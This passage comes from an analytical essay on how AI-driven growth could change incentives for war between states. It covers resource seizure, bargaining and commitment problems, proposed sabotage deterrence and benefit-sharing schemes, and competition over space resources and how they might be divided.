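The European lead lasted for centuries because rivals lacked either the incentive or the means to catch up. A six-month lead in AI would give a conqueror much less time, though it could do more in that time if its factories were doubling every few weeks. Occupying a continent takes ships, weapons and garrisons, which cannot be copied like software.

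Empire didn't always profit the country that owned it, either. In *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986), Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback found that in the decades after about 1880, British investments in the empire earned no more than investments at home. British taxpayers paid much of the cost of defence, while wealthy investors received a large part of the gains. A ruler who could send robots instead of conscripts and didn't depend on taxpayers would have even less reason to consider the burden on other people.

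### Why scarcity can lead to war

The incentive to seize a resource can grow as the resource runs out. In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Mikhail Golosov and colleagues modelled a country that can buy a resource from its neighbour or attack to get it. Whether the incentive to attack grows depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much less people buy when the price rises.

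Suppose buyers spend 100 on a resource and supply then halves. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, the price has to quadruple before buyers halve their purchases, so they end up spending 200. The remaining supply is worth twice what the full supply was worth before, and war becomes more attractive. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only 41% and spending falls to 71, so war becomes less attractive.

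Competition among the owners makes this worse. Each mining company is too small to affect the price, so it ignores how its own extraction brings war closer. A government could slow extraction to keep the peace, but Acemoglu and colleagues found that controlling prices and quantities could also cause a war that a free market would have avoided. A high price gives the buyer a stronger reason to arm and take the resource instead of buying it.

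The theory is about resources that run down, but AI could have a similar effect on resources that don't, by making hard-to-replace minerals more valuable. Chips are different because the world's computing power is growing so fast, currently 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, an invader that seized a tenth of it and added nothing would have only 3% of the total a year later.

The location of a resource also affects whether countries fight over it. In *The Geography of Interstate Resource Wars* (2015), Francesco Caselli, Massimo Morelli and Dominic Rohner tested this using the distance from oilfields to borders. They found that since the Second World War, neighbouring countries have been more likely to fight when one of them has oil near the border. When both have oil, conflict has been more likely if one country's fields are much closer to the border than the other's. Oil near a border is easier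 to capture without conquering the rest of the country.

Their results establish a pattern, but an armed dispute near an oilfield isn't necessarily an attempt to steal the oil. Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that countries almost never start major wars to capture oil, because they would have to invade, hold the territory, deal with foreign opposition and persuade companies to invest. She thinks even Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait more out of fear for his regime than out of greed. AI could reduce some of these obstacles, especially the need for outside companies with the skills to run the fields.

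### When seizure would pay

A conqueror's gain would depend heavily on the kind of resource it seized. The table compares the likely targets once AI and robots can do most work.

| Prize | What would survive a war | Use without the former owner | How long it would stay valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore and land | Nearly all | Robots could mine or build on it | Decades, unless buyers found substitutes |
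| Power stations | Depends on the fighting | Possible with spare parts and a working grid | Decades |
| Chip factories | Little, if owners disabled them | Difficult while suppliers were abroad | Years |
| Existing chips | Whatever owners didn't move or destroy | Fairly easy with enough electricity | A year or two |
| Skilled people | Many, but some would flee | Possible with coercion | Less as AI improved |

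The argument in *AGI and War* is strongest for ore and land and weakest for machines. The paper treats machines as almost as easy to capture, even though their owners could destroy or disable them.

Seizure would therefore pay best if the resource was hard to destroy, buyers had no good substitute, and the attacker could hold the territory cheaply with machines. The defender would also have to have no nuclear weapons and no allies willing to fight, and other countries would have to keep trading with the attacker. Attackers don't need AGI to find targets like this. In 2024 M23, a rebel group that United Nations experts say Rwanda supports, captured the Rubaya mining area in eastern Congo. Rubaya supplies about 15% of the world's coltan, the ore of a metal used in electronics. The experts estimated that M23 collected about $800,000 a month by taxing the trade, even though people still mined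 the ore by hand.

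## Can rivals agree on a division without fighting?

Even when seizing resources benefits the conqueror, it wastes some of them. The conqueror in the earlier example took 48 a year from its neighbour but gained only 18 overall. If the neighbour offered 25 a year in return for peace, both would do better. The conqueror would gain 25 instead of 18, and the neighbour would lose 25 instead of 48.

### Fearon's puzzle

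*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes the central puzzle about war as why it happens even though fighting harms both sides. Because of that harm, there should be a peaceful deal that both prefer. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, the stronger one would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would destroy a tenth of the value. War is then worth 54 to the stronger country and 36 to the weaker one, so both would do better with any peaceful split that gives the stronger country between 54 and 64. An explanation of a war between rational governments therefore has to show why they couldn't agree on such a split, not only that one of them expected to gain from fighting.

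Fearon found two convincing reasons why rivals can fail to agree. The first is that governments know things about their own strength and determination that their rivals don't, and they have an incentive to bluff. The second, called a commitment problem, is that no court can make a country keep its promises, so a deal that both sides prefer to war can fail because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon also considered prizes that can't be divided, such as a throne, but thought most disputes leave room for side payments. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, added that two countries could draw lots for an indivisible prize, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the damage of fighting. But the loser might then attack anyway, so this too is a commitment problem.

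Governments can easily bluff about how strong their AI is, because outsiders may not have seen a company's best model. A government could prove its strength by demonstrating the model, but this might help rivals copy it, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 apparently did.

Powell doubts that ignorance explains the longest wars, though. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, long enough for each side to learn how strong the other was. And in the 1930s, Britain became less willing to settle with Hitler as it learned more about what he wanted.

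### When power shifts too quickly

A country that expects to grow stronger wants to avoid war while it is still weak. It can promise to be generous to its declining rival later, but once it is strong it will have little reason to keep its word. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both sides would like a guarantee but know it would be worthless. The rival may therefore attack while it still has the advantage.

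In an example with invented numbers, two countries have an income of 100 to divide today and another 100 tomorrow. If they fight today, the war destroys 10% of both incomes and the winner takes the rest. If they fight tomorrow, only tomorrow's income is at stake. The declining country would win with probability 0.7 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

If the declining country fights today, it can expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 200 = 126. If it doesn't fight, it can get at most 100 today. Tomorrow the rising country will have to offer it only what a war would then be worth to it, 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = 18. The total is 118, so the declining country attacks. Both countries would have preferred a deal that gave the declining country 100 today and 30 tomorrow, but the rising country can't bind itself to hand over the 30.

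If the declining country's chance of winning today were 0.6, fighting would be worth 108 and a deal would be possible.

The result at 0.7 is close, and it depends on the assumption that the rising country sets the terms tomorrow and keeps everything that peace saves. If the declining country could set the terms, it could demand up to 28, because the rising country would expect only 72 from a war. That would bring the declining country's total to 128, just enough to prevent the attack.

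Now suppose AI raises tomorrow's income to 1,000. With a 0.3 chance of winning today, the declining country expects 0.3 × 0.9 × 1,100 = 297 from fighting. Under peace it would get 100 today and 180 tomorrow, a total of 280, so it attacks even though it will probably lose. The table shows how the thresholds change. The last column assumes that the rising country sets tomorrow's terms.

| Tomorrow's income | Chance of winning today above which the declining country attacks, if its rival sets tomorrow's terms | The same, if it sets them itself | Share of income war must destroy to deter it when its chance today is 0.7 |
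|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66% | 71% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 38% | 82% |
| 10,000 | 21% | 32% | 98% |

A richer future makes war more tempting here because the rising country can hand over only what exists today. A payment of 100 can make up for a loss of a few dozen but not several hundred.

Powell gives a general condition under which no credible offer can prevent the inefficient use of force:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

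M₁ and M₂ are what the rising and declining countries could each expect from fighting, B is everything to be divided from now on, and δ is how much they value the next period relative to this one. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period, and the right side is what peace saves. In the first example, with δ set to 1, the shift is 72 − 54 = 18 and peace saves 200 − 180 = 20, so a deal is possible if the declining country can claim enough of the saving. At a chance of 0.72, no deal would be possible because the shift would be 21.6, which is more than peace saves.

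The speed of growth therefore affects the chance of peace as well as who gets ahead. At one doubling a year, a six-month lead opens a 1.4-fold gap, which a rival might accept in return for modest concessions. The rival would be unlikely to accept the 64-fold gap that the same lead opens at one doubling a month. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that commitment problems of this kind create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before any country develops superintelligence.

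Powell also describes how the cost of deterrence can lead to war even when the balance of power isn't shifting. Suppose a country has to spend 20 a year indefinitely to deter its rival, while a war to remove the threat would cost it 150 on average, including the chance of losing. Within eight years, deterrence would have cost more than the war. Rivals that had to keep matching each other's AI and robot armies could face a similar choice even if neither was pulling ahead.

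### Whether abundance makes sharing cheap

A future worth 1,000 might instead make peace easier, because a country that can get nearly everything it wants with 900 loses very little by giving away the other 100.

Which of these arguments is right depends on how much countries value additional income once they are rich. The examples so far assume that the thousandth unit is worth as much as the first. Suppose instead that each country values only the first 100 units it receives in each period. If the declining country fights today, it has a 0.3 chance of winning. Victory gives it 90 today and 900 tomorrow, but it values only 100 of the 900, so fighting is worth 0.3 × 190 = 57. Peace is worth at least 120, which is 100 today plus the 20 that a 0.2 chance of victory would be worth tomorrow, so the country no longer has any reason to attack.

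Abundance prevents war most reliably when the country that will be strong later doesn't want much. If the declining country is easily satisfied but the rising one wants everything, the rising country will still give up only 20 tomorrow. With a 0.7 chance of winning today, the declining country can expect 133 from war and 120 from peace, so it attacks. But if the rising country is easily satisfied, it can give away 900 tomorrow without losing anything it values, so its promise to do so is believable.

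People's demand for food and medicine levels off, but governments also want security, which often depends on having more than a rival. However rich everyone becomes, one country's share of world output can grow only if another's shrinks. Abundance would help more if a country could defend itself with a small share, for instance with nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. Even then, the declining country would have to guess what its rival wanted, because a ruler who wanted everything would also claim to want little.

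### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If no country could race ahead in AI, none would have to fear a sudden shift in power. This is roughly the idea behind *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a country that tried to dominate the world with AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, and finally bomb the data centres.

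Hendrycks and his co-authors think this already describes how great powers would behave. To make it more stable, they suggest that governments agree on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of what happens inside to avoid panic.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas sabotage would have to come first, against a country that had only trained a model. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND questioned in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) whether governments could rely on sabotage to work, and warned that it could start a war. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the plan needs clearer red lines, drawn well before AI starts to improve itself. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence can work without precise red lines.

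A rival might also fail to notice that a line had been crossed. Jason Ross Arnold makes this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites can detect a data centre but not a better algorithm. A government might miss a real breakthrough, or attack because it mistook ordinary progress for one.

Research on preventive war suggests that this objection matters a lot. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro point out that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from a deliberate investment, such as a nuclear weapons programme. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of attack may prevent it. If they can't, a country may try to arm in secret, or a rival may attack over weapons that don't exist, as the United States did in Iraq in 2003. The threat of sabotage is therefore a more believable deterrent against AI that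 needs enormous new data centres than against a software breakthrough on existing chips.

Sabotage also only delays the target. The Stuxnet computer worm is thought to have wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around the end of 2009, but Iran soon replaced them. If an attack set the leading AI project back by four months, a follower that was four months behind would catch up. A follower three years behind would need nine such attacks, and the leader would presumably get better at preventing them.

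In 2025, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND examined when a government would choose a preventive attack. It would have to weigh how much worse its position would become if it waited, how well an attack would work, and what losses it would bring. An attack becomes likely only if leaders are very pessimistic about waiting and fairly optimistic about attacking. These conditions are narrower than the two-period example suggests, because the example assumes that a war would settle the matter permanently.

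History is also somewhat reassuring. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet leaders considered it in 1969, but neither country attacked. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither target had nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, so an open attack on either's data centres would be far more dangerous. Covert sabotage seems more plausible, partly because the victim might not know whom to blame.

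### Promises to share the gains

A leader that could bind itself to share the gains would give its rivals less reason to attack. The main proposals differ in how the leader would make this commitment, but under each of them someone could still break it.

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of anything above that. If it earned $5 trillion when world output was $100 trillion, it would owe $809 billion. Signing early costs little because such profits are unlikely. As they become more likely, the company will be more tempted to escape its promise, and its government might also take the money first.

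OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025, before the cap had ever applied, OpenAI removed it as part of a restructuring that left the non-profit with about 26% of the company. The non-profit may do well out of this, but there is no longer a limit on investors' returns in the extreme case the cap was meant for.

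Rival countries could also own shares in each other's AI companies and robot factories. The country where the assets are located could confiscate them, most likely in a crisis or once it no longer needed foreign investors. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. If two countries hold stakes of similar value in each other, each can retaliate, which discourages both from confiscating. This protection weakens if one economy becomes a hundred times larger than the other, because its owners would have little to lose in the smaller one.

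With direct benefit-sharing, the leader gives other countries money, medicines or access to its AI, but it can stop whenever it no longer needs their cooperation. Sharing chips is riskier for the leader than sharing vaccines, because chips do more to strengthen the recipients. Powell discusses disputes in which a concession strengthens the other side later, such as those over Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967. But countries that received only vaccines would have no way to make the leader keep supplying them. If they received chips and robot factories, they could go on producing for themselves and would have something to bargain with.

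Countries could also limit how much computing power anyone uses to develop AI, and let inspectors check. But a country could cheat by hiding a data centre, and would be most tempted to do so close to AGI, when a few extra months might matter most. Countries would also have to keep renegotiating the limit, because at the recent pace of algorithmic progress the same computing power would allow much more capable AI within two years.

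A country may abandon an agreement even when its rival isn't cheating. Under the nuclear deal of 2015, inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to its limits, and the United States withdrew in 2018 anyway. A rival can also use what it learns from inspections to choose targets if the agreement fails. Still, inspectors could make a surprise less likely. If a country that expelled them needed a year to gain a dangerous lead, the others would have that long to respond.

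The most ambitious proposal is for several countries to build AGI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what should be done if the first AGI project might become a de facto world government. It tentatively favours a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes. Votes proportional to population would be risky because a country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the project would receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, since they might otherwise steal the model or attack the project.

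The member that controlled the data centres could break this agreement once it had a working system and no longer needed its partners. A company's staff might be able to do the same. Members could reduce the risk by placing essential parts of the project in different countries, so that no one could run the system alone. The promise to outsiders is weaker still, because they would have no vote and, once the members' lead was large enough, no way to retaliate.

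Forethought also wants the first agreement to be temporary, so that members can design a permanent one later with AI's help. Its precedent is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that began under interim terms in 1964. The United States held about 61% of the votes at first, and later accepted permanent terms that reduced its control. But Intelsat needed other countries' telephone networks to complete its calls. If AGI left one member much stronger than the rest, that member could use the renegotiation to demand more.

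### What governments have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but they haven't agreed to divide what it produces. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi decided that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September.

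Later that month, at a summit in Washington, the two leaders set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI".

An incident channel could help with Fearon's information problem. If AI agents from one country accidentally broke into the other's infrastructure, their government could use the channel to explain that it hadn't ordered an attack. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* points out that whether this would work depends on details such as what counts as an incident and who answers the call. Even a good channel wouldn't make promises binding. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings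 Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI shouldn't conduct major military actions autonomously. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement after the talks. In China's published account, Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would check that the other was complying.

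Human control might reduce the danger of an accidental war if both governments kept to it. It wouldn't stop either from using AI to become much stronger, and Bessent said that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States "must stay ahead". Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). He was making a political remark, but he described AI as a contest for position, and abundance does least to help rivals agree in that kind of contest.

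Some other arrangements spread access to AI. In July, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). The Gulf states obtained American chips for investment and political concessions. These deals give some countries a better chance to share in the gains, but none guarantees the rest of the world a share of the income from AGI.

The truce over chips and minerals is the closest thing Washington and Beijing have to a bargain over resources, although Head Topics notes that Beijing's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned neither chips nor minerals. The truce's short renewals require little trust, because neither side has to give up much before it sees what the other does. Short renewals would work less well if AI could transform the balance of power between one renewal and the next.

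## Could claims in space make a temporary lead permanent?

Almost all the energy and material in the solar system belongs to nobody. In his Forethought essay, Davidson describes a second way for one country to outgrow the others, which is to take these resources first. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that could collect the rest, and had enough raw materials to use it, might multiply its output a billion times.

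### Keeping a lead and enlarging one

The more modest of Davidson's two claims is that a country could make a temporary lead permanent by taking space resources in proportion to its output. He imagines that the United States gets so far ahead in technology that it produces 90% of world output. It would eventually reach the limits of technology, and other countries would catch up. But if it had taken 90% of the solar system's resources by then, the other countries would have few resources left to use their equally good technology on.

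As an invented example, suppose the leader owns 40% of Earth's resources and gets 13.5 times as much output from each unit as its rivals do, so it produces 90% of world output. Once the rivals match its technology, its share of output falls to 40%. But if it had meanwhile taken 90% of the solar system's resources, which dwarf Earth's, its share would stay at about 90%.

Davidson's bolder claim is that a country with 60% of world output might end up with more than 90% of the solar system, because whoever starts claiming resources there first would get most of them. He finds this plausible but doesn't try to settle the question. Rivals that expected this outcome would have good reason to intervene. The leader could promise to respect their sovereignty, but it would struggle to make that promise credible.

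### Why starting first might matter so much

A Dyson swarm is a vast cloud of solar collectors orbiting the sun. Launching enough collectors from Earth would take far too long, so the usual plan is to send a few machines to an asteroid, where they mine material and build collectors. Those collectors power more mining, which produces more collectors, until there are enough to form the swarm.

A short lead in collecting material in space could become a large one because most of the growth happens at the end. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a 2013 plan by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in which machines collect material for 31 years and mine 99% of it in the last four. A follower on the same schedule but four years behind would have mined about 1% as much when the leader finished. The essay also estimates that after four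 years of growth the leader's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area. If the leader had spent $500 million to start, a rival starting then would have to spend $40 billion to catch up.

As with factories on Earth, a head start matters more the faster the machines multiply. The table shows the leader's share once the two have claimed everything, if both start with the same number of machines.

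| Time for machines to double | Leader's share, follower 4 months behind | Leader's share, follower 1 year behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 56% | 67% |
| 3 months | 72% | 94% |
| 1 month | 94% | 99.98% |

A lag of four months, like that of open AI models, would hardly matter at one doubling a year.

A commenter on the essay accepts that a one-year gap would be decisive, but thinks anyone able to build self-replicating industry would therefore start immediately, on Earth as well as in space, leaving no such gap. The essay's author replies that a weaker country might devote all its resources to space while stronger ones were competing on Earth. It might also pass its project off as ordinary asteroid mining, though the author gives this only a 20% chance of working, and even then not for long.

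In another comment, someone who appears to be Davidson guesses that Earth has so much room for growth that one country could become dominant before space mattered. The essay gives about 70% of the weight to competition on Earth and 30% to the race for the sun. These weights are personal guesses, as is the essay's estimate that construction could begin between 2035 and 2060. No one has yet built a factory that can copy itself even on Earth, where repairs are much easier.

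### Could the leader stop others from following?

A leader that had already left Earth might try to trap its rivals there by filling nearby orbits with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) estimates that a rocket passing through low Earth orbit today has about a one in two million chance of a fatal collision, mostly because it gets through in about eight minutes. Even after a severe chain reaction of accidental collisions, about 78% of launches would succeed, so each successful launch would cost at least 28% more.

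Deliberately released debris could do more. If every millimetre-sized fragment destroyed any rocket it hit, as the note's worst-case formula assumes, 10,000 tonnes would stop about four launches in five. But rockets could carry shielding. The debris would also fall back to Earth over time, so the leader would have to keep replacing it, and it couldn't launch thousands of tonnes secretly. Forethought concludes that debris probably wouldn't close off space, though it worries more about a leader that already has a self-sustaining base beyond Earth. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* adds that there may be better ways to block launches. For example, armed forces have probably studied how to shoot down ascending missiles, and the same weapons might work on rockets.

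### Could it defend what it took?

The first country to collect sunlight in space could still lose it, because a rival can build closer to the sun and shade its collectors. *3 stages* predicts that this would start a race towards the sun that ends only when the collectors overheat or melt. The country with the most heat-resistant collectors might win that race even if it started late. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep others out by force.

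Researchers who expect defence to be easy are mostly thinking about other stars. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever gets it first could keep it indefinitely. Sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy might take only minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output, so the owner of the sun could claim the other stars too. *3 stages* explains why attacking a distant star system would be hard. An attacker 100 light years away can't know what defences its weapons will meet when they arrive, and must wait another century to see whether they worked, by which time the defender may have rebuilt.

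None of this protects collectors around our own sun, which is about eight light-minutes from Earth. The collectors would be millimetres thick and follow predictable orbits. *3 stages* predicts that early fights between spacecraft will strongly favour the attacker. The United States, Russia, China and India have all shot down satellites of their own, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* attributes a disproportionate share of the trackable debris in orbit to a few of these tests. A swarm of billions of collectors would survive the loss of a few, but in its first years it would be much smaller and therefore more vulnerable.

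Easy defence would also protect the leader's rivals. *3 stages* guesses that between two stars with full swarms, an attacker would have to use five times as much energy as the defender, or perhaps 20 times. If similar ratios held around one star, a leader with 90% of the energy, nine times as much as everyone else combined, could overrun its rivals at five to one but not at 20 to one. Strong defence therefore supports Davidson's modest claim that shares would freeze, but makes it harder for the leader to take the remaining 10%.

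### What the law allows

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which binds the United States, Russia and China, bans countries from appropriating any part of outer space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. Every country may explore and use space freely, and each government is responsible for what its companies do there.

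The treaty doesn't mention ownership of material that someone has dug up. In 2015, the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own and sell the asteroid and other space resources they obtain, but disclaims American sovereignty over celestial bodies. Luxembourg, the UAE and Japan later passed similar laws. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the ocean. The comparison is weaker for a company that mines an entire asteroid, because nothing would be left for anyone else.

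The Artemis Accords, a set of American-led principles from 2020, state that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) reports that 67 countries had signed by mid-2026 and that China is promoting a rival framework for lunar research. The accords aren't a binding treaty, so they show how the signatories interpret the 1967 ban on national appropriation but can't impose that interpretation on China or Russia. They also provide for "safety zones" around a country's operations, where others should coordinate before entering. Only a few ridges near the Moon's south pole get almost constant sunlight, and a safety zone around one of them could amount to occupation.

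Davidson's argument is about sunlight, and the law on that is even less clear. The treaty permits countries to use space, which includes collecting sunlight, but building a swarm that left almost none for other countries looks more like appropriation by use, which the treaty forbids. *3 stages* argues that such a power grab would be completely legal today, because each step has a precedent. For instance, Japan and the United States met little objection when they kept the asteroid samples from their Hayabusa2 and OSIRIS-REx missions. But those samples weighed about 5 grams and 122 grams, and governments that accepted that might not accept losing almost all of the sun's light.

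No court can force a country or company to obey the treaty. Marcuzzi and Terzi expect whoever arrives first to have the most influence on the rules, much as the East India companies did where European law did not reach. They also think governments will hesitate to restrain their own space companies while they are competing with rivals abroad.

### Who can reach space in late 2026

SpaceX already dominates the first step, getting to orbit. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate that its share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from under 10% in 2014 to nearly 80% in 2025. The average cost of launching a kilogram into low Earth orbit has fallen from about $15,000 in the early 2000s to less than $4,000. SpaceX reuses its boosters, which pays only if they fly often, so it created its own demand for launches with Starlink, a network of broadband satellites that accounted for 72% of its launches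 in 2025.

SpaceX's much larger Starship rocket is still in testing. On 13 November 2026 a Starship put 26 Starlink satellites into orbit, and the next day the launch tower caught the returning upper stage for the first time, according to Engadget's *SpaceX successfully catches Starship after launch for the first time* (2026). The booster exploded after aborting its return. The Vanguard USA's *SpaceX Catches Starship Upper Stage From Orbit on Flight 15* (2026) reports that SpaceX hasn't yet shown it can refuel a Starship in orbit, which it needs to do for its planned Moon landings. Musk said in 2022 that a launch could eventually cost less than $10 million, but SpaceX hasn't disclosed what the November flight cost, according to Financial Express' *How does catching a rocket with giant steel arms help SpaceX* (2026).

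Large-scale orbital data centres exist only as plans. On 25 November the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator that assigns radio frequencies, approved SpaceX's application for a million data-centre satellites called Starmind. The American Astronomical Society, Amazon's satellite business and the satellite operator Viasat had asked the FCC to refuse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Eight other companies have plans, but none has FCC approval.

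If SpaceX left the second half of the satellites until the last two years and each Starship carried 26, it would have to launch about 26 times a day. According to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026), each satellite would have up to 250 kilowatts of power. The full million would therefore have up to 250 gigawatts, less than a quadrillionth of the sun's output. SpaceX would also have to keep launching replacements from Earth, whereas Davidson's argument depends on machines that can build their successors in space.

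Starmind is better evidence about who gets the useful orbits and frequencies near Earth. SpaceX already has nearly 10,000 satellites, and Marcuzzi and Terzi think these take up room that later entrants would need. The FCC's deadlines partly address this, because a company that doesn't launch in time can't keep others waiting for the same frequencies. But other governments had no vote on the licence.

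### Dividing space in advance

*Persistent Path-Dependence* describes three ways to allocate star systems, and each would also work for the sun's energy. Under "finders keepers", the most powerful group at the time of settlement takes the most. An auction favours the richest, so a country with 90% of world output might buy about 90% of what was for sale. The organisers could share the proceeds with everyone else, though. Governments could also agree on a planned division, which could follow any principle, good or bad.

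The choice of principle would greatly affect each country's share. The United States has about 25% of world output and 4% of the world's population, while India has about 18% of the population and a much smaller share of output. Americans would lose a great deal by accepting equal shares per person, and would have even less reason to accept them after pulling ahead. Agreement should be easier while nobody knows who will lead. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that a rush of separate settlements could make a worldwide agreement much harder to reach later.

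The rules for mining the deep seabed show how a division of resources in space could work and how it could fail. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to mine there has to propose an area big enough for two mines and split it into halves of equal estimated value. An international authority then chooses one half to reserve for developing countries or its own mining arm. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining the international seabed under American law. The Moon Agreement of 1979, an earlier attempt to treat the Moon's resources as a common heritage, failed. Fewer than 20 countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China aren't among them.

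Enforcing a division would be easiest before any industry in space could sustain itself. All the machines would still have to leave from a few launch sites, where inspectors could check the cargo, and other countries could refuse to supply parts. Once machines in space could build their own replacements, cutting off supplies from Earth would achieve little. A country might even be able to win by leaving the agreement openly, because the Outer Space Treaty lets any country withdraw with a year's notice, and machines that doubled monthly would multiply about 4,000-fold in that year.

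An agreement could instead give each country its own machines in space from the start. Each country would then have something to defend and some means of retaliating, but the agreement would have to stop any country from expanding in space much faster than the rest.

Davidson's bolder claim would be much more credible if machines in space began making most of their own parts from local material and doubled in number faster than rivals could copy them. It would look weak if several countries reached that point within one doubling of each other. His modest claim depends more on whether the leader could protect its solar collectors from sabotage and shading, and on whether other countries accepted its claims in space. An early test could come on the Moon if one country set up a safety zone on a sunlit ridge and another landed there without asking.

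## Does a division of resources last once it is made?

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world could later split, with one part outgrowing the other. In his Forethought essay, Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of output. A bloc with more than half of output can outgrow everyone else, so 51 of them could trade only among themselves until the other 49 had a negligible share. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. If every new majority were as small as possible, the group would shrink to 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2. A member of the original 51 who couldn't predict the splits would have about a 4% chance of being in the last pair, so people who expected repeated splits might prefer that no one start the process.

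Davidson gives four reasons why they might start anyway. They might accept the risk, as coup plotters do even though a coup makes the next one more likely. A shared ideology such as democracy might hold them together. AI might let them make binding promises never to split. Or the leader might be a single country, whose government could stop 51% of its economy from breaking away. He finds the reasons based on ideology and government the most convincing.

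Shared ideology has a mixed record of keeping groups together. China and the Soviet Union were both communist, but each came to accuse the other of betraying communism, and their troops fought on the Ussuri River in 1969. A government can prevent secession more reliably, but people can still fight over who controls it, and the winners can then leave the losers behind.

### Robbery without cost

The economist James Jordan studied this problem in *Pillage and property* (2006), which introduced "pillage games." In these games, any coalition can rob a weaker one with no cost and no risk of failure. In the simplest version, wealth is the only source of power, so a group can impose a new division if everyone who would gain from it is together richer, before the change, than everyone who would lose. People whose holdings wouldn't change stay out of the fight.

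Suppose the total wealth is 100. If two holders have 50 each, neither can rob the other, because neither is richer. If three holders have equal shares, two of them can combine their wealth, about 67, to rob the third and end up with 50 each.

If four holders have 25 units of resources each, three of them could rob the fourth and have about 33 each. But two of the three could then rob the third. If the third holder foresees this, it will refuse to join the first robbery, since keeping 25 is better than ending up with nothing. Without its help, the other two have only 50 units against 50, so the four-way division survives.

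Jordan (2003), in *Majority rule with dollar voting*, found that a division can never be overturned only if one holder has everything or two have half each. A larger collection, called the stable set, also includes divisions that someone could overturn, but only by starting a sequence like the one above. Holders can't move directly from one division in the stable set to another, but they can move from any division outside it to at least one inside it. The set includes equal division among any number of holders that is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on).

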